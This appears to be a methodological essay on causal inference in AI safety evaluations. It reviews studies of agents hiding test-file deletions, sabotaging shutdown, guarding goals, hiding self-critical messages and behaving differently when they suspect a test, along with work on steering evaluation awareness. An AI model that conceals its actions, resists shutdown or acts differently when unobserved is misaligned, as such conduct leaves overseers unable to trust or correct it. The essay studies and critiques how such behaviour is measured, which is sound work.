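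The right placebo depends on which explanation it is meant to rule out. Adding a sentence about the project's move to a new server would test whether any extra text makes the agent more careful, but not whether the notice works by making the tests seem important.

Training experiments also need placebos. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet themes, 4.5% did. If training on harmful examples produces a similar rate, the harm in the examples may not be the cause.

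### A study of watched and unwatched agents

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) used five conditions in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* to investigate which aspects of being observed affect agents. In each session, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI has consciousness. The main score was the growth in their vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total) from the first round to the last. Each condition had 20 sessions, but the vocabulary score excluded one incomplete session in the AI-auditor condition.

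| What the prompt described | Growth in variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers monitoring and evaluating the agents | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| The same monitoring, with no mention of a university | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| The same monitoring by an AI auditor, with no humans watching | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| No monitoring, and complete isolation | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| An audience of university researchers, but no monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

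The condition without a university separates the effect of the observer's prestige from the effect of being observed. The AI auditor condition separates the effect of monitoring in general from that of monitoring by people, and the audience condition separates the effect of having readers from that of being evaluated. The prompt for the isolated agents keeps words such as "monitored" and "recorded" but negates them. If the words alone had an effect, the results in this condition should have resembled those in the monitored conditions.

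These are sensible conditions to add, but the vocabulary results are weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the ten pairs of conditions differed clearly: monitoring by university researchers and an audience without monitoring. The 4.3-point difference between watched and isolated agents was not clear. The AI auditor condition didn't differ clearly from any other, so the conclusion that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones has little support. The paper also describes the auditor condition inconsistently, in one place as a reworded version of the unmonitored prompt. The audience condition clearly produced longer messages than all the others, but only by about 3%.

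The reported replication is puzzlingly close. Two sets of 20 sessions gave the same average to a tenth of a point in three of the four repeated conditions, and differed by half a point in the fourth. Given how much the sessions varied, independent averages would typically differ by one or two points. Agreement this close would be very unlikely by chance, so it needs an explanation before the replication can count as support.

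Even a clear result would only be about vocabulary. An auditor would usually want to know whether agents are more honest or more careful when someone is watching, and using more varied words does not necessarily mean that they are.

### What a score stands for

In *Measuring what matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread problems with construct validity. Gupta and colleagues looked at the nine benchmarks categorized as safety benchmarks in the review's published data. Four don't define what they are supposed to measure, and eight have no human results for comparison. Nine is a small sample, but without a definition, nobody can judge whether a benchmark's scores measure the intended concept.

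High agreement between evaluators doesn't show that their labels are correct, because two evaluators can agree that an answer looks deceptive even if neither can know whether it is false. DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, has a reported 97.1% agreement with human labels, but Gupta and colleagues read its scenarios and found that 18% lacked the facts needed to establish the truth.

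A 2026 experiment on goal guarding shows how a narrow score can mislead when people give it a broader name. Goal guarding means acting to protect one's current goal from change. In a common test of it, an agent that defends computer systems learns of a plan to turn it into one that attacks them. The plan threatens the agent's own goal and would also harm the world, so a reaction could mean self-preservation or concern for others. The researchers separated the two by testing all four combinations:

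| | Harm to the world | No harm to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the agent's goal | The original test | The agent gets a harmless new job |
| No threat to the agent's goal | The agent keeps its job, but a harmful successor will work alongside it | A neutral control |

The bottom-left combination is the most informative because the agent has nothing of its own to protect. There, the original detector, which counted only covert action, flagged a reaction from Claude Opus 4.6 in 12% of 60 runs. A second classifier, which also counted open objections such as a warning in the agent's report, flagged a reaction in all 60. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which acted covertly, both methods flagged 92% of 24 runs. Using the original detector's score to measure concern about harm would therefore have made Gemini appear far more concerned than Opus.

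The detector identified covert action correctly, but it was a mistake to treat its score as a measure of whether the model reacted at all. The researchers almost dropped another model, Minimax-M3, as inactive before the new classifier showed that it usually objected openly. The new classifier matched one person's labels on all 35 transcripts used to check it, which is encouraging, but the test was small. The researchers dropped runs that timed out, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

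### When the same score means different things in each arm

A score can also mean different things in different arms of one study. Suppose the invented researchers compare the project's files before and after each run, so they detect every deletion. Without the notice, the agent hides 120 of its 132 deletions. With it, the agent hides 12 of 72 and reports the other 60, asking someone to review them. The deletion rate falls by 10 points, but the rate of hidden deletions falls by 18 points, from 20% of runs to 2%. If the agent had instead hidden 72 deletions in each arm, the notice would have had no effect on concealment, and the deletion rate would still have fallen by 10 points.

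Every run was scored correctly in both cases, so lower evaluator error rates would not help. A difference in scores can represent a difference in honesty only if a deletion is equally good evidence of dishonesty in both arms. To check this, researchers can sample deletions from each arm and record what the agent said about them.

### The UK study of twelve factors

The same problem arose in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from the UK AI Security Institute. It investigated what leads models to take actions that break norms or go against people's intentions, which it calls unsanctioned behaviour. An example is an assistant that hides a message recommending its own discontinuation. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments and classified 21% as unsanctioned.

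They varied 12 factors at random and independently of one another, with a few exceptions where a factor didn't suit an environment. Six were strategic, meaning that they changed what the model might gain or risk by misbehaving:

- whether the prompt gave the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted
- whether the model faced replacement or another threat
- whether people would review its actions
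- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its written reasoning was supposedly private

The six non-strategic factors were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, in which *p* is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour:

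$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

The intercept *b* depends on the model and the environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 each for a stated goal and a goal conflict. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 2% rate to about 3%, or a 50% rate to 60%.

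Clarifying instructions had effects of comparable size. The most influential non-strategic factors were telling the model to avoid actions people would disapprove of and telling it whether to act independently or consult people. Neither changes what the model could gain by misbehaving.

The researchers also estimated how much of the explained variation in behaviour came from the strategic factors. They fitted the regression with no factors, only the strategic ones, only the non-strategic ones, and all twelve. If *D*, *A*, *B* and *C* measure how well these four versions fit the data, the strategic share is

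$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A - D) + (C - B)\right]}{C - D}$$

The strategic factors' share is the average of what they add on their own and what they add to the other six factors. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and overall it was slightly above half. It depends on which factors the researchers chose, so it does not measure how strategic models are in general. The researchers found no clear trend in the share as models became more capable.

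The results for individual factors are more informative. Stating a goal or goal conflict increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect, as the researchers had expected. Human review of the model's actions had less consistent effects. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference, although it should matter a great deal to a model that misbehaves to achieve something. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models aren't strongly driven by consequences. But the clues about whether the action would work were often subtle, while the scenarios described goal conflicts over several paragraphs, and the researchers don't know what the models believed.

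#### What the scores and factors stood for

In one environment, a user asks the model to email a colleague with objections to a purchase of computer chips. A run counts as unsanctioned if the model doesn't send the email. The three Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted the same as sabotage. The conflict may therefore have made these models more cautious rather than more disobedient.

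The researchers repeated the analysis without the four environments whose scores they considered most ambiguous. The effects of goals and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, and the strategic factors explained less of those models' behaviour. One of these four environments asked models to check transcripts for cheating before recommending whether to continue with a deployment. Many models never read all the transcripts, so a recommendation to continue could result from either carelessness or concealment. The researchers classified 51% of runs in this environment as unsanctioned.

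The factors also changed more than one belief. Among the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats raised the odds that a model would say it suspected a test by a factor of up to about two. Some of the effect of goal conflict could come from this suspicion, although the data were too weak to show whether suspicion changed behaviour.

The way the researchers built the environments could also have biased the results. Early versions produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised the environments until it appeared. Suppose someone keeps revising a scenario that contains a threat and stops as soon as the model misbehaves. Removing the threat will then probably reduce misbehaviour even if threats have no effect on the model, because almost any change to a scenario chosen for its high rate of misbehaviour will lower that rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem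 by testing each revision on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. Some bias may remain, because their tests included goal conflict and other suspected causes more often than they left them out.

UK AISI concludes in the summary that the results support the view that some earlier incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment. The paper uses the more cautious word "unsanctioned" because "misaligned" would suggest that the model's values differ from people's, and it presents no direct evidence on whether they do. The paper's wording fits the results better, since a model could get an unsanctioned score for asking its user a question.

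### Matching the evidence to the claim

Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers often describe misalignment in stronger terms than their evidence allows. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects, such as misleading people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, through experiments that rule out other explanations.

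A prompt can be the cause in the third kind, so a randomised notice with suitable placebos could qualify. It would still support only a claim about the notice's effects, not about the agent's intentions.

Gupta and colleagues give the example of experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, even when the prompt told them to allow it. Some researchers interpreted this as self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task explained much of the behaviour. The models did sabotage their shutdown, but calling this self-preservation assumed a motive that the experiments hadn't established.

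One objection is that waiting for better evidence can be dangerous. Demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reports, and that their standard concerns how researchers describe results. The distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain in practice, because governments and companies often respond to the description, and a cautious title may get less attention than the risk deserves.

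Others object that words like "deception" help the public understand a risk quickly, or that strict standards could stifle early exploratory work. Gupta and colleagues would keep the words but have each study define them, and would allow exploratory work as long as researchers label it exploratory.

### Whether construct validity is part of identification

Esterling and colleagues argue that a causal claim needs assumptions about its labels as much as it needs random assignment. Researchers nearly always want to say that one named thing causes another. Without assumptions about what the names stand for, they can conclude only that whatever they did had some effect on whatever they measured. So a claim about enforcement and turnout doesn't follow from the postcard trial alone, even if the trial was perfect. Esterling and colleagues also reject the psychologist Donald Campbell's view that internal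 validity comes first, because knowing that something had an effect is of little use without knowing what it was.

Holland, by contrast, starts from the measured variables and treats identification as a question about the relation between them. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke accept that any account of what the cause really was goes beyond that relation and is speculative. Separating the relation from its explanation is useful in practice. When the placebo arm showed that the notice might work by making the tests seem important, the researchers had to reconsider their explanation, but the difference of −10 points was still correct. A company that plans to paste the same notice into the same agent's prompt can use that number without knowing why the notice works.

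Esterling and colleagues answer that even a modest description of two conditions has to label them, and that researchers seldom limit themselves to such a description. They cite an experiment in which researchers sent people postcards threatening to reveal their voting records to their neighbours. The researchers presented the result as evidence about social pressure, but describing the postcard that way is already an interpretation.

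Identification requires construct validity when the estimand names a broader concept, such as honesty, instead of the literal treatment and outcome. If the other assumptions hold, random assignment can identify the effect of adding this exact notice on the deletion of a test file. Identifying the effect of being watched on honesty also requires assuming that the notice changes no other relevant belief and that deletions reflect dishonesty equally in both arms. Researchers can make this distinction clear by reporting the literal result first, then the broader claim with the assumptions it needs and the evidence for each.

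## Why a sound result answers only the pair that was run

Suppose the invented study has no faults. The shuffle worked, every run had its own workspace, the scores are right, and the logging notice does lower the deletion rate from 22% to 12%. A manager then asks how often the agent would delete the failing test if the prompt said that logging was off. The researchers never ran that condition. The 22% rate comes from runs with no notice, so it may not apply to a prompt that says logging is off, even though that sounds like the opposite of the notice.

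### Two worlds with the same data

Call the new condition *c*. Here are two invented worlds in which the manager's question has different answers:

| | Notice (*a*) | Silence (*b*) | "Logging is off" (*c*) | Off minus notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 12% | 22% | 22% | +10 points |
| World 2 | 12% | 22% | 60% | +48 points |

In World 1, the agent treats being told "logging is off" the same as being told nothing about logging. In World 2, an agent told nothing about logging thinks someone may be recording it, and the new sentence removes that worry.

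The study's data depend only on how the agent behaves with the notice and in silence, which is the same in both worlds. Any given set of results is therefore as likely in World 1 as in World 2. This means that any method of estimating "off minus notice" from the results gives the same answers, equally often, in both worlds. But the true difference is +10 in World 1 and +48 in World 2, so no method can be reliably right in both, whether the study has 1,200 runs or 12 million.

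What the data do fix is the notice rate:

$$E[Y(c)] - E[Y(a)] = E[Y(c)] - 0.12$$

The first term is a share, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the contrast could be anything from −12 to +88 points. The silent arm doesn't appear in the formula. More runs would make the 12% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 100 points wide.

The same goes for the repairs in earlier sections. A better evaluator or a cleaner workspace makes the 12% and 22% figures more accurate, but it adds no runs under *c*. Leaving the faults in place doesn't help either, because bias in an estimate of "notice minus silence" doesn't make it a valid estimate of a different comparison.

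World 2 is plausible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a particular marker more often when its prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation pushed the marker rate close to zero. A statement that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, though many designers would have treated the two statements as interchangeable.

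*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) makes the same argument about maintaining an agent's skills. When a better model comes out, developers may delete any instruction whose removal doesn't lower the agent's test scores. A skill for streaming a living-room camera might include tips on using the camera and a rule that every resident must consent. If the residents consented in every test, the agent scores the same with or without the rule. No statistic from those tests can then distinguish the two versions of the skill, even though the agent can behave completely differently under each when a resident refuses.

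Zhan and colleagues later ran the missing condition. They pruned twelve skills for each of four models, testing each deletion only on authorised tasks. This removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the clauses, and 31 of the 48 pruned skills had no clauses left. All 48 still passed the authorised tests used for pruning. They then repeated the same requests with one fact changed, such as whether a resident had consented. Across the four models, the agents carried out 38 of 432 unauthorised requests with the full skills and 265 of 432 with the pruned ones.

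The figures show that the gap can be very large when nobody has checked for it, but not how often developers make this mistake. The pruning was deliberately mechanical, and the devices were simulated, apart from a small check with one real camera.

### When a fault seems to change the question

One objection is that a flawed study often answers a different question from the one its designers intended. In an invented trial, researchers give 200 novices a chatbot and tell another 200 not to use one. Everyone in the first group uses it, and 120 of them (60%) finish the task. In the second group, 50 people use a chatbot anyway. Thirty of those 50 finish, as do 50 of the other 150, so the group's rate is 40%. The researchers wanted to compare AI with no AI, but perhaps they measured the effect of AI compared with limited AI use.

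Whether random assignment identifies the effect of "a little AI" depends on what the phrase means. If it means a ban that a quarter of people ignore, random assignment identifies the 20-point difference, because the researchers assigned the ban. If it means receiving a small amount of AI help, random assignment doesn't identify the effect, because the participants chose whether to use AI, and those who broke the rule may have been the most determined or the most stuck. Comparing the 50 rule-breakers (60%) with the other 150 (33%) has the same problem.

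The original question, how AI compares with no AI, has no single answer either. Without AI, the 50 rule-breakers could all have failed or all have finished, so the control group's rate could have been anywhere from 25% to 50%. The effect of AI is therefore between +10 and +35 points, before allowing for chance. The range spans 25 points rather than 100 because the other 150 people worked without AI, so their results are known.

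Sometimes a fault changes the pair for every run in a way that the researchers did randomise. The −4 points from the mixed workspaces was a real effect of this kind, but it applies only to mixed workspaces.

The complier effect is a harder case for the claim in this section's title. The researchers put the notice in a file that the agent opened in 60% of runs, and they randomised only whether the file was there. They then divided the file's effect of −10 points by 0.6 and estimated that *reading* the notice had an effect of about −17 points. They seem to have compared reading the notice with not reading it, although nobody assigned that pair.

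The extra information came from the premise that an unread notice does nothing. Without that premise, nobody knows how the silent arm's 132 deletions divide between the 360 or so runs that would have opened the file and the 240 that wouldn't. The first group could account for none or all of them, so its deletion rate without the file could be anything from 0% to 37%. With the file, its rate was 1.7%, so the effect on these runs could be anywhere from −35 to +2 points. The premise narrows this range to −17. Researchers could test the premise by adding a third arm with an empty file of the same name.

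This example also had an advantage over the manager's question, because the study included both runs in which the agent read the notice and runs with no notice. The only missing information was which of the runs without a notice to compare with those in which the agent read it. The manager's question can't be answered by sorting runs this way, because there are no runs with "logging is off".

Zhang warns that the comparison with compliers holds only partly for agents that choose when to use a skill. A person's willingness to take a drug may be fairly stable, but an agent may open a skill in one run and ignore it in the next run of the same task. Even a correct estimate for the runs that would open a skill might not measure the effect of the skill's contents. If merely listing the skills in the prompt improved every run, the estimate would be positive even if their contents were useless.

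### Premises that link one pair to another

A bridging assumption is a stated premise that links the pair that was run to a different pair. The invented study could support several answers to the manager, depending on which premise the researchers are willing to defend:

| Premise about "logging is off" | Off minus notice |
|---|---|
| None | −12 to +88 points |
| The agent deletes at least as often as in silence | +10 to +88 |
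| The deletion rate is within 5 points of the silent rate | +5 to +15 |
| The deletion rate equals the silent rate | +10 |
| A second study found that it is 15 points above the silent rate | +25 |

The second row may be less safe than it looks. An agent told that logging is off might find the mention odd, suspect a test, and behave better than it would if logging were not mentioned.

Researchers have to run both conditions to test whether they are equal, and failing to find a difference isn't enough to show that they are. With 100 runs of each and a deletion rate of 22% in both, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −11 to +11 points, so the test could miss quite a large difference. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 530 runs of each condition, nearly as many as in the original arms. Researchers who can do that many runs should probably compare "logging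 is off" with the notice directly instead of relying on the premise that two conditions are equal. The premise is more useful when someone has already tested it thoroughly, or when the new condition is too dangerous or expensive to run at scale.

**A bounded gap.** If *g* is the difference between the "off" rate and the silent rate, then

$$\text{off} - \text{notice} = (\text{silence} - \text{notice}) + g = 10 + g$$

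If *g* is at most 5 points in either direction, the difference between "logging is off" and the notice is between +5 and +15. The study's 95% interval for "silence minus notice" was about +6 to +14, and including that uncertainty widens the range to about +1 to +19. Researchers can also report how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The "off" rate would have to be more than 10 points below the silent rate before "logging is off" led to fewer deletions than the notice. A small pilot under the new condition can show whether the limit is reasonable. In World 2, where *g* is 38, even 50 runs would almost certainly rule out a limit of 5.

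**Transport between populations.** The manager might instead want to know what the original notice would do on the company's own projects. This keeps the two conditions but changes the tasks, a problem that Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) call transportability. In *External Validity*, they define it as a licence to transfer an experimental effect to a new population where researchers can only observe. Their method starts with a causal diagram of the original population and adds markers, called selection nodes, to show which parts of the system might work differently in the new one.

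If the two populations differ only in their mix of task types *z*, the effect in the new population is

$$\sum_z P^*(z)\; E[Y(a) - Y(b) \mid z]$$

where *P*\*(*z*) is the share of type *z* in the new population. This is how an earlier section got −2 points for a company whose projects were mostly from family B. But if the company also tells its agents to finish as fast as possible, the notice may work differently on every type of task. A selection node then points at the deletions themselves, and no reweighting of the old results will correct for it.

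*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines an effect as transportable if all causal models that fit the diagram and the available data imply the same effect. So the two worlds also serve as a general test. If two models fit the diagram and the data but imply different effects, the effect isn't transportable. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure for deciding this from the diagram. The answer depends on the diagram being correct, though, and leaving out a selection node is a substantive claim that somebody has to defend.

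*Variable selection for transportability* (2019) names two conditions that are easier to check. The first, s-admissibility, requires that tasks with the same recorded features respond alike in both populations. Researchers can test this by running both experimental conditions on a few company projects of each type. The second, transport-positivity, requires that the original study covered every type of task in the new population. Researchers can check this against a list of the task types in the study. If a fifth of the company's projects are of a type the study never included, the effect on those projects could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, which leaves a 40-point range for the overall effect.

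**Chaining.** Suppose a second invented study compares "logging is off" with silence and finds a difference of +15 points. Subtracting the first study's result gives

$$(c - b) - (a - b) = 15 - (-10) = +25$$

The silent condition cancels only if both studies ran it with the same model, prompt, tools and budget, on the same task mix, and scored it by the same rule. If the second team used harder tasks, or counted skipped tests as deletions, the +15 and the −10 are differences from different baselines.

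A quick check is to compare the two silent arms. If the first has a deletion rate of 22% and the second 35%, something has changed. Similar rates are reassuring but don't prove that the conditions match, because the effects of harder tasks and a more lenient evaluator could cancel out.

Chaining also reduces precision. With 600 runs in every arm, and rates of 22% and 37% in the second study, the interval for +25 would extend about 6.6 points either way. Comparing the notice with "logging is off" directly in one study would narrow that to about 4.7 points either way, with half as many runs.

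### From tests to deployment

The same problem affects almost every safety test, because people usually want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use. The relevant pair is the model in a test and the same model in deployment, but most tests include only the first.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes agents that follow one policy under evaluation and another in deployment. If an agent can recognise which situation it is in, good test results fit both an agent that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when tested. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish them because, as in the argument about the two worlds, a condition is missing, in this case deployment.

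Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far the two behaviours can diverge, which depends on how much information about the situation reaches the parts of the model that make the decision. An agent that can't tell a test from deployment can't treat them differently on purpose, so checking whether the model can tell the difference may help support an equality premise. The check is imperfect because a probe can miss information that is present.

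In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models could recognize tests designed to see if coding agents sabotage safety research. They separated the effect of an unrealistic environment from that of an unusual task, since either can give a test away. To isolate the environment, they took tasks from their own institute's everyday use of a coding agent and reran them in the test environment. When the models compared these runs with the originals, the best of them identified the test only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

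All the models that made the comparison judged the sabotage tests to be more test-like than real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The equality premise therefore has good support for everyday tasks, but weaker support for the tasks in which the researchers found no sabotage.

Souly and colleagues point out that some of this suspicion may be harmless. If a company asked a deployed model to do such unusual work, the model might suspect a test there too, so the test would still represent deployment. This is plausible, but it can't be checked until somebody deploys a model for that kind of work.

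### A simulated deployment

OpenAI found a way to check the premise for ordinary chat. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. A grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools. After the new model was released, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

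*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) first examines whether the simulation looked like a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classified each as an evaluation or real use. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 discussed the oversight process in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the samples from traditional alignment tests.

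These rates show that the simulation removed most of the obvious cues, but not that the model behaves the same way in both settings. To test that, the researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release. They used two simpler forecasts as baselines. One came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other assumed that the previous model's rates would not change.

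| Comparison | Simulated deployment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Correct direction, all comparable cases | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rates | 6 of 9 categories | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rates | 11 of 20 categories | Previous model's rates: 9 of 20 |

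The first row is the most impressive, although three of the baseline's six misses were for extremist content. Challenging Prompts had found no such failures in any of the models, so it predicted no change and was counted as wrong each time. In the last row, the simulation won in slightly more categories than the previous model's rates did, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the result did not support the main preregistered hypothesis.

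The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separated the common kinds from the rare ones would do well on this measure. The median error, which OpenAI gives as 1.5-fold, is more informative. With an error of that size, a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have a forecast of 15 or 7.

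The worst forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies. The forecast was 1.7, too low by a factor of 21.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues chained two comparisons. The forecast had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2. They added a linking condition in which GPT-5.4 replied, still in the simulation, to conversations from its own deployment:

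$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{linking rate}} \times \frac{\text{linking rate}}{\text{real rate}}$$

The first ratio isolates the change in conversations, because the model and the simulation stay the same. The second isolates the difference between the simulation and the real product. Chaining the ratios is sound because both use the same linking rate, from the same runs and grader. Most of the largest errors came from the second ratio.

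The researchers add that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They measured the effect of changing the conversations inside the imperfect simulation, so this figure holds only if the change would have had the same effect in the real product. This assumption seems reasonable for most categories but is less obvious for calculator hacking, which depends on a working browser.

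Williams and colleagues also tested transport by repeating the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent private data to 2.44-fold with WildChat. Older conversations from different users were still useful, but the change in population made the forecasts measurably less accurate.

For coding agents, the main difficulty is imitating the tools. The best imitation used extra information about the original files and tool results. With it, a model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Without that information, the model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

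This is probably the best available evidence that tests can predict behaviour in deployment, because the researchers eventually observed both. But we can't assume the result holds for the next release, since people may use a more capable model differently or give it new tools. The method also can't detect behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and the rarest failures may be the ones that matter most.

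### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Some researchers try to make a test resemble deployment through activation steering. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes two kinds of prompt, then add or subtract it while the model runs. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) derived their pattern from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

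They measured the effect of steering as

$$\Delta J = J(\text{steered}) - J(\text{unsteered})$$

where *J* is an average score for how clearly the model states that it is being evaluated. Both terms came from the same 1,000 test prompts. The experiment therefore compares a steered test with an ordinary test, and deployment doesn't appear in it. To learn about deployment, researchers have to assume that a model steered away from suspecting a test behaves as it would in real use.

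Steering can change what models write about being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the model QwQ showed awareness of a test on 22.9% of a sample of harmful requests. Steering in one direction lowered this to 0%, and steering in the other raised it to 54.7%. But a rate of 0% shows only that the model stopped expressing the suspicion. Heidari and colleagues found that internal and written signs of awareness were only weakly correlated, with coefficients below 0.19 in all six models they studied.

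Steering may also change behaviour directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that the steering pattern can overlap with the one that makes a model refuse requests. If steering makes a model both less suspicious and less likely to refuse, the lower suspicion may not have caused the drop in refusals. Assuming that steering works only through awareness is like assuming that a notice has an effect only if it is read, and is at least as hard to defend.

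Another problem is that evaluation awareness comes in more than one kind. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) separated cases where the model Qwen3-32B thought the user was testing its abilities from cases where it thought the user was testing its limits. The study used 55 harmful prompts that had produced a lot of suspicion, with 500 runs for each prompt and setting. Without steering, the model complied in 57% of the abilities cases and 25% of the limits cases.

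Steering changed the mix of the two kinds as well as the total. Among runs in which the model was suspicious, the share that mentioned only a test of limits was 43.9% without steering, 37.7% when the researchers steered away from awareness, and 19.4% when they steered towards it. Two interventions that suppress awareness equally could therefore have different effects on behaviour. Steering also affects which runs are suspicious, so Zhuang and Aranguri don't treat the changing mix as a causal effect.

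Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences of each kind into the model's reasoning. The choice of sentence changed compliance by up to 21.9 points, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which kind raised it. They limit their causal claim to the difference between the two kinds of sentence and don't extend it to behaviour in deployment.

A result of no change is also hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness barely changed one model's rate of self-preserving answers, while raising awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words indicating awareness had appeared in only 0.8% of the model's answers before steering, so there may have been little to suppress. The lack of change is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave the same way in deployment as in the test.

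The most direct test of the premise uses a model whose deployment behaviour is already known. Researchers can train a model to behave differently when it sees signs of an evaluation, then check whether steering restores the deployment behaviour while those signs are still present. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues in which steering moved such a model towards its deployment behaviour. This is encouraging, but a deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to steer than one that arose by itself.

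### Teams of agents

Research on the security of multi-agent systems often tests a suitable attack but doesn't compare the team with a single agent. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40% of runs against a team of five agents. If it would also succeed in 40% of runs against one agent, the team is no more vulnerable than a single agent. If it would succeed in 10%, working as a team has increased the vulnerability. Neither running more attacks on the team nor comparing two ways of organising it can distinguish these cases.

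Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, audited 44 works that evaluate the security of such systems. The comparison that a work needs depends on its claim:

| Claim | Comparison needed | Works that made it |
|---|---|---|
| The team inherits a single agent's weakness or makes it worse | The team and a matched single agent | 6 of 21 |
| The failure has no meaningful single-agent version | The same team with the relationship in question changed | 12 of 36 |

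The two groups overlap. Collusion belongs in the second row, because one agent can't collude with itself. A suitable comparison would keep the same agents and change who can send messages to whom. One benchmark in the audit, MESA, does this by removing or masking the channels between agents.

The works without a single-agent comparison may still be right. An evaluation can show that an attack succeeds against a particular team of agents, and a company that runs that team should want to know. The missing comparison matters when someone claims that interaction between the agents caused the failure. Even a single-agent comparison can fail to isolate the effect of interaction, because replacing a team with one agent may also change the tools, memory and permissions. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that changed with it.

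### Tools, replacements and equal budgets

Claims that a tool or skill "helps" an agent can refer to at least three pairs. In this invented example, a module is an add-on that looks up advice for the agent, and using it costs as much as five extra steps:

| Configuration | Total budget | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 10 steps | 40% |
| No module | 15 steps | 50% |
| Module A | Equivalent of 15 steps | 50% |
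| Module B | Equivalent of 15 steps | 55% |

Switching on module A might raise an agent's success rate by 10 points, and replacing A with B might raise it by another 5. Yet if the agent without a module gets the same budget as the agent with A, their success rates might be equal. These results are compatible because each compares a different pair, but nobody could calculate the third from the first two.

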